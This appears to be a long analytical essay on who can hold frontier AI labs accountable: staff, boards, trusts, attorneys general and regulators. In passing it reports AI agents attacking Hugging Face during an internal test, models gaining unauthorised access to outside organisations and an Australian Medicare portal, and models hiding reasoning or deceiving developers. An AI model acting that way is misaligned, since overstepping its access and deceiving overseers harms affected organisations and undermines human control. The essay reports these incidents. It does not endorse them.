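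Astral Codex Ten says the accusations "now seem to be false" and that OpenAI probably punished people close to the leak to make a point. This is possible, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. OpenAI had good reason to worry about its secrets, because weeks earlier the authorities had arrested a man accused of bugging its meeting rooms. The researchers' explanation would look much stronger if it turned out that OpenAI had let off employees who used Signal for work unrelated to safety.

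California's SB 53 might be of limited help to the three researchers. Their jobs probably made them covered employees, and the law protects warnings to superiors about a catastrophic risk. But neither METR nor Greenblatt is on its list of those who can receive a report. To win, the researchers would have to show that OpenAI fired them for what they said inside the company.

The firings may discourage other employees from speaking up, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could grant this modest request without admitting fault. The company had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shown a harmless brainstorming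 document to three outside researchers.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 in his first post on X, which had more than 700,000 likes and 140 million views a day later. According to Alberto in *The Singularity Paradox*, Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and had never spoken publicly about his fears. He quit within two weeks of METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which had shocked him. The investigation that Korbak assisted thus helped to prompt the best-known resignation in the industry.

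Coxon's resignation had its quickest and clearest effect inside the labs. The Irish Times reported that employees urged top executives to pause development, and that researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind went public with their own fears. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with it. Coxon may have affected the timing, but Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July and could have started the 3,800-word essay before the resignation.

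The pollster David Shor found that the importance voters attached to AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year. It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, according to figures Mowshowitz collected. AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September, but Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) links the fall to the executives' statements, not to Coxon's.

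After Coxon's resignation, members of Congress became much easier to meet. Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, had arranged to see one representative, but about six came and asked how much time they had. Senators discussed making AI companies prove that they were taking reasonable care to prevent harm. But many of the bills under discussion predated the resignation. The FRONTIER Act and a bill requiring labs to be able to shut down their models both dated from July, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The resignation got a great deal of attention but did not lead to a federal law. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax, and the House had one week left before its election break.

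Other people who resign probably won't get the response that Coxon did. Mrinank Sharma's warning when he left the same company in February had no comparable effect. Coxon spoke after the Hugging Face attack had made the danger easy to picture. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, began his own resignation essay in October by admitting that the genre had become "something of a cliché".

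Robinson's essay may still have told outsiders something that Coxon's post had not. Robinson was worried less about extinction than about everyday carelessness, and he had written the safety report for Astra. Someone who can describe how a lab decided that a particular model was safe enough gives outsiders more to examine than another researcher expressing fear does.

### Bengio's letter

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio addressed an open letter, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He argues that safety work at the labs is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that America must get there before China, and each company's claim that only it can be trusted to go first.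 He also doubts that governments will regulate in time.

Bengio says he is not judging people who stay. He accepts that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that employees have far more information and resources for doing good than the public does. He asks them to consider honestly whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and focused on making their own work as safe as they could. These colleagues seem very similar to Hirschman's officials.

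Bengio has an interest in the answer, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and needs staff. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work when he wrote that it lacks "time, and people like you". His interest doesn't make him wrong, and LawZero also makes his advice more practical, since a researcher who moves there can go on working on safety. But she would lose access to the most capable models, which is part of the advantage he concedes to those who stay.

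### The dispute over "Against SURA"

Scott Alexander replied to this kind of appeal in a post called "Against SURA", where SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supporters of SURA think a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if its rivals will carry on. They also think concerned employees should quit, "regardless of whether they're in capabilities or alignment roles" and whether or not their company is better than its competitors.

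Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a worldwide pause. Plan C covers what happens if there isn't one. In the version quoted by Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the more careful companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can. They then spend their lead making it safe, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Mowshowitz's summary of the argument and his replies go like this:

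| Alexander's claim, as Mowshowitz summarises it | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|
| Many actions that make a pause likelier also make disaster likelier if the pause never comes | True in general, but often false of the particular actions in question |
| A pause is best but improbable, so a large share of the good outcomes come through Plan C | True, and Alexander's strongest point |
| People should therefore support a pause while preparing for Plan C | True of the world as a whole, but not obviously of each person or group |
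| SURA ruins the chances of Plan C | Extreme versions could hurt it, but reasonable ones probably help even Plan C |
| SURA makes sense only on some combination of four assumptions | The four assumptions support SURA, but it could be right even if all of them were false |

The first of the four assumptions is that making AI safe is close to hopeless, at least during a race. Mowshowitz is very unsure about this. He largely accepts the second, that racing is wrong in itself, though he doesn't usually think in terms of absolute moral rules. He also accepts the third, that work at the frontier uses up valuable time. The fourth is that resignations help to raise awareness, and he thinks quitting while raising the alarm "obviously works". Coxon's case supports him on awareness, but it is much weaker evidence that awareness leads to a pause.

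Whether a wave of resignations would help depends on how much it raises the chance of a pause and how much it lowers humanity's chance of coming through safely without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a pause, and that humanity's chance of coming through safely is 90% with a pause and 60% without one. The overall chance is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 63%, and 54 of those 63 points come from Plan C, the case without a pause. If resignations raise the chance of a pause to 15% but cut the chance of coming through safely without one to 57%, the overall chance falls to about 62%. If they cut the chance without a pause only to 59%, the overall chance rises to about 64%.

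Now suppose the race is much more dangerous, with only a 20% chance of surviving without a pause. The overall chance of survival starts at 27%. If resignations again raise the chance of a pause to 15% and lower the chance of surviving without one by three percentage points, the overall chance rises to about 28%. So two people who agree about the effects of resignations can still disagree about whether to resign, because one is more hopeful about Plan C.

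The strength of Alexander's case also depends a good deal on the job. Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. His departure took little or nothing away from safety work. If Korbak had left voluntarily during the METR investigation, OpenAI would have lost the person pressing for METR to have more access. SURA advises both men to quit, which seems to be its weakest part.

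Other critics attacked Plan C itself. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, grew up admiring Alexander, but he thinks Plan C is equivalent to a crude plan for American domination, because under both, the good guys should accelerate. Alexander replied that he had said many times that he would prefer everyone to pause or, failing that, the most safety-minded companies to agree to pause. Pace quotes this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) and still finds the position deeply distasteful.

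In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the proposal that a lab pause alone. A lab could halt its capabilities research, move those staff to safety and product work, and start again if nobody followed. It would give up much less than by closing down, and it would test whether rivals were only waiting for someone to go first. The proposal also gives employees something to ask for without resigning. Irving admits that making the pause conditional is difficult because the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others had responded.

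A researcher who accepts Alexander's argument for staying still faces the problem Hirschman described, that almost any deterioration can seem like a reason to stay. She can protect herself by writing down now what would make her leave, such as the lab training a model after its own safety team advised against it, and giving the note to a friend outside the lab.

### Staff organisations and labour law

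Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. Mishkin asked people thinking of leaving to also consider how they could use their leverage if they stayed.

The quarrel over SURA put Alexander in touch with organisers, and in November he proposed that lab employees form unions, or something like them. These groups wouldn't need a majority vote or official recognition. Astral Codex Ten suggests that two people behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough to begin. They could demand fair procedures before dismissals, a deadline for letting in outside evaluators, or figures on how much computing power goes to safety. They could also make executives' promises more believable, because somebody inside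 the company would protest if executives broke them.

The most ambitious suggestion is a pact between staff at rival labs. If Altman told his researchers they had to build a less readable model before Anthropic did, they could ask Anthropic's staff to strike if Anthropic built one. Each group could then refuse to build it without fearing that the other lab would take the lead. This deals with the main obstacle to influencing a race, but only between labs with organised staff, so Meta or a Chinese company could still build the model.

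US labour law supports part of this plan. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers fired after walking out of a freezing machine shop. A company therefore can't lawfully fire researchers merely for forming a group to ask for better whistleblower protection.

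But the act doesn't protect supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others on the company's behalf, and courts also exclude managers who set policy. Alexander doesn't mention this in his proposal. Many of the senior researchers a lab most needs to keep are team leaders, so the people with the most leverage may have the least legal protection. They may not need it, because a lab will be reluctant to fire them, as Alexander says of top researchers in general.

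Legal protection also depends on the purpose of the protest. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees may campaign on issues beyond their own workplace if these affect their interests as employees, but that the connection can become too weak. Protests over the staffing of a safety team or the automation of researchers' own jobs probably qualify, but a strike against releasing a dangerous model might not. Alexander accepts this, and says employees could still strike but would lose their protection against being fired.

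Since a 1938 decision, employers have been allowed to hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay or conditions, even when the strike is protected. The replaced strikers remain employees, and if they offer to return, they are entitled to suitable jobs as these open up. Alexander's description of strikers being replaced and then fired therefore isn't quite right.

Public criticism of a product carries a separate risk. In 1953 the Supreme Court held that a television station could fire technicians for disloyalty after they handed out leaflets during a pay dispute that attacked the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. Lab employees who publish a leaflet calling their model unsafe would be better protected if they connected the criticism to their working conditions, for example by saying that the company punishes people who report faults.

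The pact between labs is the legally weakest part. Antitrust law generally doesn't apply to workers pursuing their own interests. But in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a union can lose this exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose terms on others. A pact that executives had quietly encouraged could look like a way for the companies to limit competition through their staff. Alexander says his example may be borderline legal, and he would welcome a court case for the publicity, but employees named in the lawsuit might not.

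A union would also represent its members, whose interests are not always the public's. He suggests automation as a popular first issue because it threatens researchers' jobs, and on that issue the members' interests may match the public's. They could diverge if a long pause threatened the value of the members' shares. Employees might more safely start by asking for written rules on what they can tell outside evaluators and a fair hearing before any dismissal. These are clearly working conditions, so the law is more likely to protect employees who ask for them together. Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI for similar terms after it had fired them.

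## Boards, trustees and attorneys general as judges

After OpenAI fired them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni took their complaint to the groups that oversee the company. Employees can warn, petition or quit, but a board of directors can dismiss a chief executive, and a state attorney general can sue a charity's directors. How well boards and attorneys general can judge a lab's leadership depends on what they can see, how independent they are of the executives, what the law lets them do, and whom they answer to.

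### The duty to balance

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's business arm. Their directors must balance profit against both the interests of the people the company affects and the company's stated public benefit. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may look after workers or the public only so far as this also serves shareholders in the long run.

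The statute doesn't say how much weight each deserves. Directors meet the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve of it. Suppose a board learns that delaying a model for three months would cost $5 billion and slightly reduce the risk of a serious accident. If the directors study the evidence and have no conflict of interest, they can lawfully vote either way. Owning the company's shares isn't by itself a conflict, even though it can bias a director's judgement.

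Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Together they must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. The statute says that directors owe no duty to other people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. Somebody injured by a model may have a claim under other laws, but she can't ask a court whether the board gave her interests enough weight. Because a lab affects nearly everyone, its directors could otherwise face one lawsuit demanding a slower release and another demanding a faster one. But the restriction also prevents non-shareholders from suing when directors ignore interests they are required to consider. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this kind of company "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable to other stakeholders".

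Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 made such a lawsuit much easier to bring. Shareholders previously needed 2% of the company, which would be worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported. They now need only $2 million in shares, or about 24,100 shares at the $83 price The National expected. A few rich employees could therefore pool their shares and ask a court to decide whether their directors had neglected the public. They would still have to satisfy the usual rules for suing on a company's behalf, and they would probably lose if the board had looked into the matter properly.

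Delaware law also expects directors of any company to make a real effort to learn about the gravest dangers in its business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the lawsuit, managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety. A lab's directors could face a similar claim if they had no regular way to hear about test results that revealed dangers. Even with a good procedure, though, a board may hear only what executives choose to report.

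### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole company and had no shareholders to please, so on paper few directors were better placed to put the public ahead of profit. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

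The outside directors had trouble finding out what the company was doing. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. For example, *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, reports that Altman told the board a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the panel had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. A director learned of the test from an employee, who stopped them after a long board meeting with the executives and asked whether they knew about it.

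That autumn Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took their own complaints about Altman to the outside directors. At the directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He described the memo under oath in October 2025, in Musk v. OpenAI. Most of the screenshots in it had come from Murati, and he admitted that he hadn't checked some of her claims with the people involved. He sent the memo to the three outside directors but not to Altman, because he feared Altman would make the evidence disappear.

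On Friday 17 November the four directors other than Altman and Brockman dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Murati became interim chief executive, but by Sunday night the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch.

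On Monday Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a public letter threatening to leave unless the whole board resigned and brought Altman and Brockman back. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him.

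### Opposite verdicts on the same man

The staff and the board reached opposite conclusions about Altman within three days, but they had different information. The directors had seen the memo, while most employees had seen only a short announcement. The directors would not explain further, even when senior staff pressed them, because details might have exposed the executives who had spoken to the board. Employees therefore had to weigh what they knew of Altman against accusations that nobody would describe to them.

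Employees also stood to lose money, because a planned sale of staff shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was in doubt without Altman. Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave fairly safe, and some employees later told Business Insider that they felt pressure to sign. The letter therefore shows that the company couldn't function without giving the staff what they wanted, but it is weak evidence that 700 people each concluded that Altman was honest.

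Ignorance and money can't explain every signature, though, because Murati and Sutskever, who had supplied the board's evidence, signed the letter too. Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal and would do everything he could to reunite the company. On Friday the directors had asked whether they could rely on what Altman told them, but by Monday everyone at OpenAI had to choose between keeping the company together under him and watching it fall apart. According to the staff's letter, the directors had said that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true of a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity, but few employees would want to hear it.

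A board can be right about a chief executive and still handle his dismissal so badly that he returns in a stronger position. OpenAI's directors were better placed than the staff to judge Altman's candour with them. But they were much worse at predicting how employees and Microsoft would react, and they gave Altman no chance to answer the memo.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The new directors expressed confidence in Altman and gave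 him back his seat on the board.

The review was more thorough than the old board's inquiry, but Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI also didn't publish the evidence, so outsiders can't weigh it. The distinction between trust and safety offers limited reassurance, because a board relies on its chief executive for much of what it knows about safety. If Toner's account is accurate, Altman's lack of candour was itself a safety problem, even if nobody feared a particular model.

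### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had "stolen a charity" by turning it into a business. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to remove both men from their posts, undo the company's restructuring and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm.

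At the trial in the spring of 2026, people who had worked closely with Altman testified publicly. Murati said he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. When asked about being called a liar by people he had done business with, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that." Murati's testimony supports what the directors said in 2023 about Altman's candour, but it is not an independent source because she had supplied much of the original evidence.

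On 18 May, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. He had three years to sue over the charity and two over unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, and the jurors thought he had known enough to sue by 2021. Musk had testified that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from having it stolen. He said he would appeal. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reported that an antitrust claim remained unresolved.

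The case did far more to inform people about OpenAI's leadership than to judge it. After the verdict, OpenAI's lawyer said the company had always been faithful to its mission, and Musk still claims that Altman betrayed it. The jury didn't decide either claim. Musk was also an awkward representative of the public, because he owned a competing AI company and, by OpenAI's account, had once wanted control of OpenAI's business.

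### The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

Nobody owns a charity, so American states rely mainly on their attorneys general to make sure charities use their assets for their stated purposes. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and operated in California, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, both had authority over it. Engadget noted that Judge Gonzalez Rogers was reluctant to undo their work.

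In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business. Former employees, rival companies and charities objected. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. That September the attorneys general wrote to the company about deaths linked to ChatGPT, including a teenager's suicide, and said they expected better protection for children. OpenAI had good reason to satisfy them, because SoftBank could cut its planned investment by $10 billion if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of the year.

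OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business, OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The attorneys general agreed not to object, on terms that included these:

- The foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them.
- When OpenAI Group's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
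- The foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's, whose meetings he may attend as an observer.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The second of these terms is stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law. In the example of a three-month delay, the $5 billion would no longer count against safety. But somebody still has to decide which questions are about safety, and executives could describe the same delay as a commercial choice. The committee's stated power is to stop a model's release, but the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal test.

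The foundation isn't very independent of the business it controls. When the restructuring took effect, everyone on its board except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board, including Altman. The foundation promised that within a year at least two of its directors would serve only on its own board, but two could not outvote the rest. The foundation also has more to give away when OpenAI's shares rise, so even directors who care only about charity have a reason to favour growth.

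Jennings and Bonta were more independent than any of these directors, because they held no shares and owed their jobs to voters. They could also demand documents that OpenAI would not have shown a journalist. But their authority came from charity law, and their offices had no AI researchers who could tell whether a model was safe. They answer only to the people of Delaware and California, although OpenAI's models affect people everywhere. They probably had the most leverage before the restructuring, when OpenAI still needed their approval. To enforce its terms now, they would have to notice a breach and be willing to fight a very rich company over it.

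Other labs won't necessarily face the same scrutiny. Anthropic designed its own oversight, and because it was never a charity, no attorney general could bargain with it over giving up charitable control.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and chose the first five trustees, who were to serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. They would also receive advance notice of certain important board actions.

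A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't published the details, and so hadn't shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. That criticism was fair, because people may be reluctant to use a power that others can easily take away.

The trust now elects a majority of a seven-member board. At the time of the October prospectus, it had four trustees and an empty seat. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government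 on national security. They have no financial stake in the company, so they have less reason than most to flatter it. But none of them made a career in AI safety research, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

The trustees' choice of directors partly supports his view. In April 2026 they appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, he and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, made up the board's safety and risk committee. After years of bringing medicines to market, Narasimhan knows a good deal about weighing evidence of harm before a launch, but he would still need researchers to explain what it means when a model hides its reasoning.

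### What the share listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The prospectus divides them into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but no more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
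| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before and wanted protection from pressure by outside shareholders. The single Class F share lets the founders elect the directors the trust doesn't choose. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to use the share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders.

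This protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to abandon an expensive safety measure, but also from those who think the founders are being reckless. The founders include the chief executive and the president, so in effect the leadership helps choose the directors who supervise it. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at $83 a share, although each has pledged to give away 80%.

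The trust is meant to keep the board independent, but it also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so Anthropic does not need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, where she can help pick candidates for the board.

If the trustees became convinced that Dario Amodei was racing recklessly, they couldn't fire him themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and the prospectus gives them no role in setting strategy. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected to dismiss him, or replace those directors with people who would. They would also need someone to tell them what was wrong in the first place. Advance notice of a major decision might not help much if the problem was in a test result that only a few researchers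 understood.

The founders might then fight back with the employees' help, since together they can apparently overrule the trust. According to Mowshowitz, employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, which favours those who joined early and became rich. Anthropic's staff may therefore be able to defeat the trustees by voting, without having to threaten to leave as OpenAI's staff did to defeat their board. That would be more orderly, but they could know as little about the trustees' reasons as OpenAI's staff knew about the memo. The trustees would do well to work out in advance how much evidence they could show employees without exposing their sources.

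The balance of power will shift if the founders leave. Once fewer than three of them have remained at Anthropic for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins. When it ends, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it, according to the Lebanese news site Libnanews. The employees' special votes end at the same time. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees could eventually become the most powerful people at Anthropic. By then, Anthropic may already have made the decisions that most worry its critics.

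The public cannot vote for trustees, and only the company and large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms. The trustees are better protected from pressure to make a profit than OpenAI's directors are, but the public can remove an attorney general more easily than a trustee.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has no board of its own with power to overrule its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet is an ordinary listed company whose directors have no legal duty to balance profit against a stated public benefit. In practice, they still have plenty of freedom. If they delayed a model because an accident might ruin the company's reputation, a court would almost certainly accept that the delay served shareholders' interests. A delay would be harder to justify on those grounds if the risk fell mostly on other people and the company would profit by taking it.

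Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares with ten votes each. They can therefore outvote every other shareholder, much as Anthropic's founders can, but no outside trust chooses most of Alphabet's directors.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, about which the public learned very little. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure closer to a nonprofit's. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting that independence. When DeepMind employees opposed the Pentagon contract in 2026, they could appeal to Hassabis, Dean and Pichai, but no trustee had the job of asking whether the deal served the public.

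## Regulators and outside evaluators as judges

A regulator's authority doesn't depend on how a lab's board is set up, so it applies to Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Outside evaluators such as METR have no legal authority, but they understand the models better than most officials do. Neither group owns shares in the labs or hopes for promotion there. But they mostly assess whether models are safe, which is a narrower question than whether a lab's leadership serves the public.

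### Testing a model and judging its makers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as ways to check claims about a model's capabilities and protections. An evaluator can check these claims well and still learn almost nothing about the company's executives. Even if testers find that a new model refuses to help with weapons and stays inside its test environment, the executives may have halved the time for testing or lobbied against rules that would bind them next year. A careful lab can also fail more tests than a careless one because it searches harder for faults.

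Government institutes such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute also focus on models, which they examine under voluntary agreements with the labs. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the American team found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The team at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, then found a way to exploit them. This took skill, but it showed only that the product had a weakness, and OpenAI had invited the team to look.

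An outsider judging a lab's leadership would need to know what executives did after hearing bad news. Few outside bodies can demand to know who received a test result, what they decided and what they gave up.

### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can require documents and other information to check that a company is complying, and can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Act also lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and tell it to withdraw a model from the European market.

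The Commission had been much weaker a few months earlier. In May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, and separately asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, connects these questions to the Hugging Face attack and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient.

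A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, and it is unclear how much legal force these requests had. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company need not reply to a simple request from the office about an AI system (as opposed to a model), but it can be fined for a misleading reply.

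Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly governs models placed on the European market, whereas most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If she is wrong, the strongest regulator of AI models has little power over the models that worry lab employees most.

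### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

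A company also violates SB 53 if it doesn't follow its own framework. This comes closer to judging leadership than a model test does, since it lets the state penalise executives' broken promises. But the executives write those promises and can weaken them if they publish the new version with their reasons. The law would probably have allowed Anthropic to remove its pledge to pause.

Illinois law will also require audits from 2028. Auditors can check whether a company did what it said it would do, which can't be determined from model tests or incident reports. But AI companies release new models every few months, so many will come out before the audits begin. In November 2026, members of Congress were still debating a bill to require independent security audits nationally.

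The current national arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as one reason for letting in new evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But it is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would face embarrassment at worst.

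### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September.

More than ten weeks passed between the access and the notice. OpenAI's staff apparently didn't know about the access until August, so a regulator who had asked them in July would have learned nothing about it. From August until the notice, some people at OpenAI knew about a breach of a foreign government's system that the government may not have known about. Premise 2, that insiders see trouble before others do, holds for those later weeks but not for the earlier ones.

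The reporting rule in California's SB 53 might not have helped. The law generally counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Any report would also have gone to an office in California, which had no duty to notify the Australian government.

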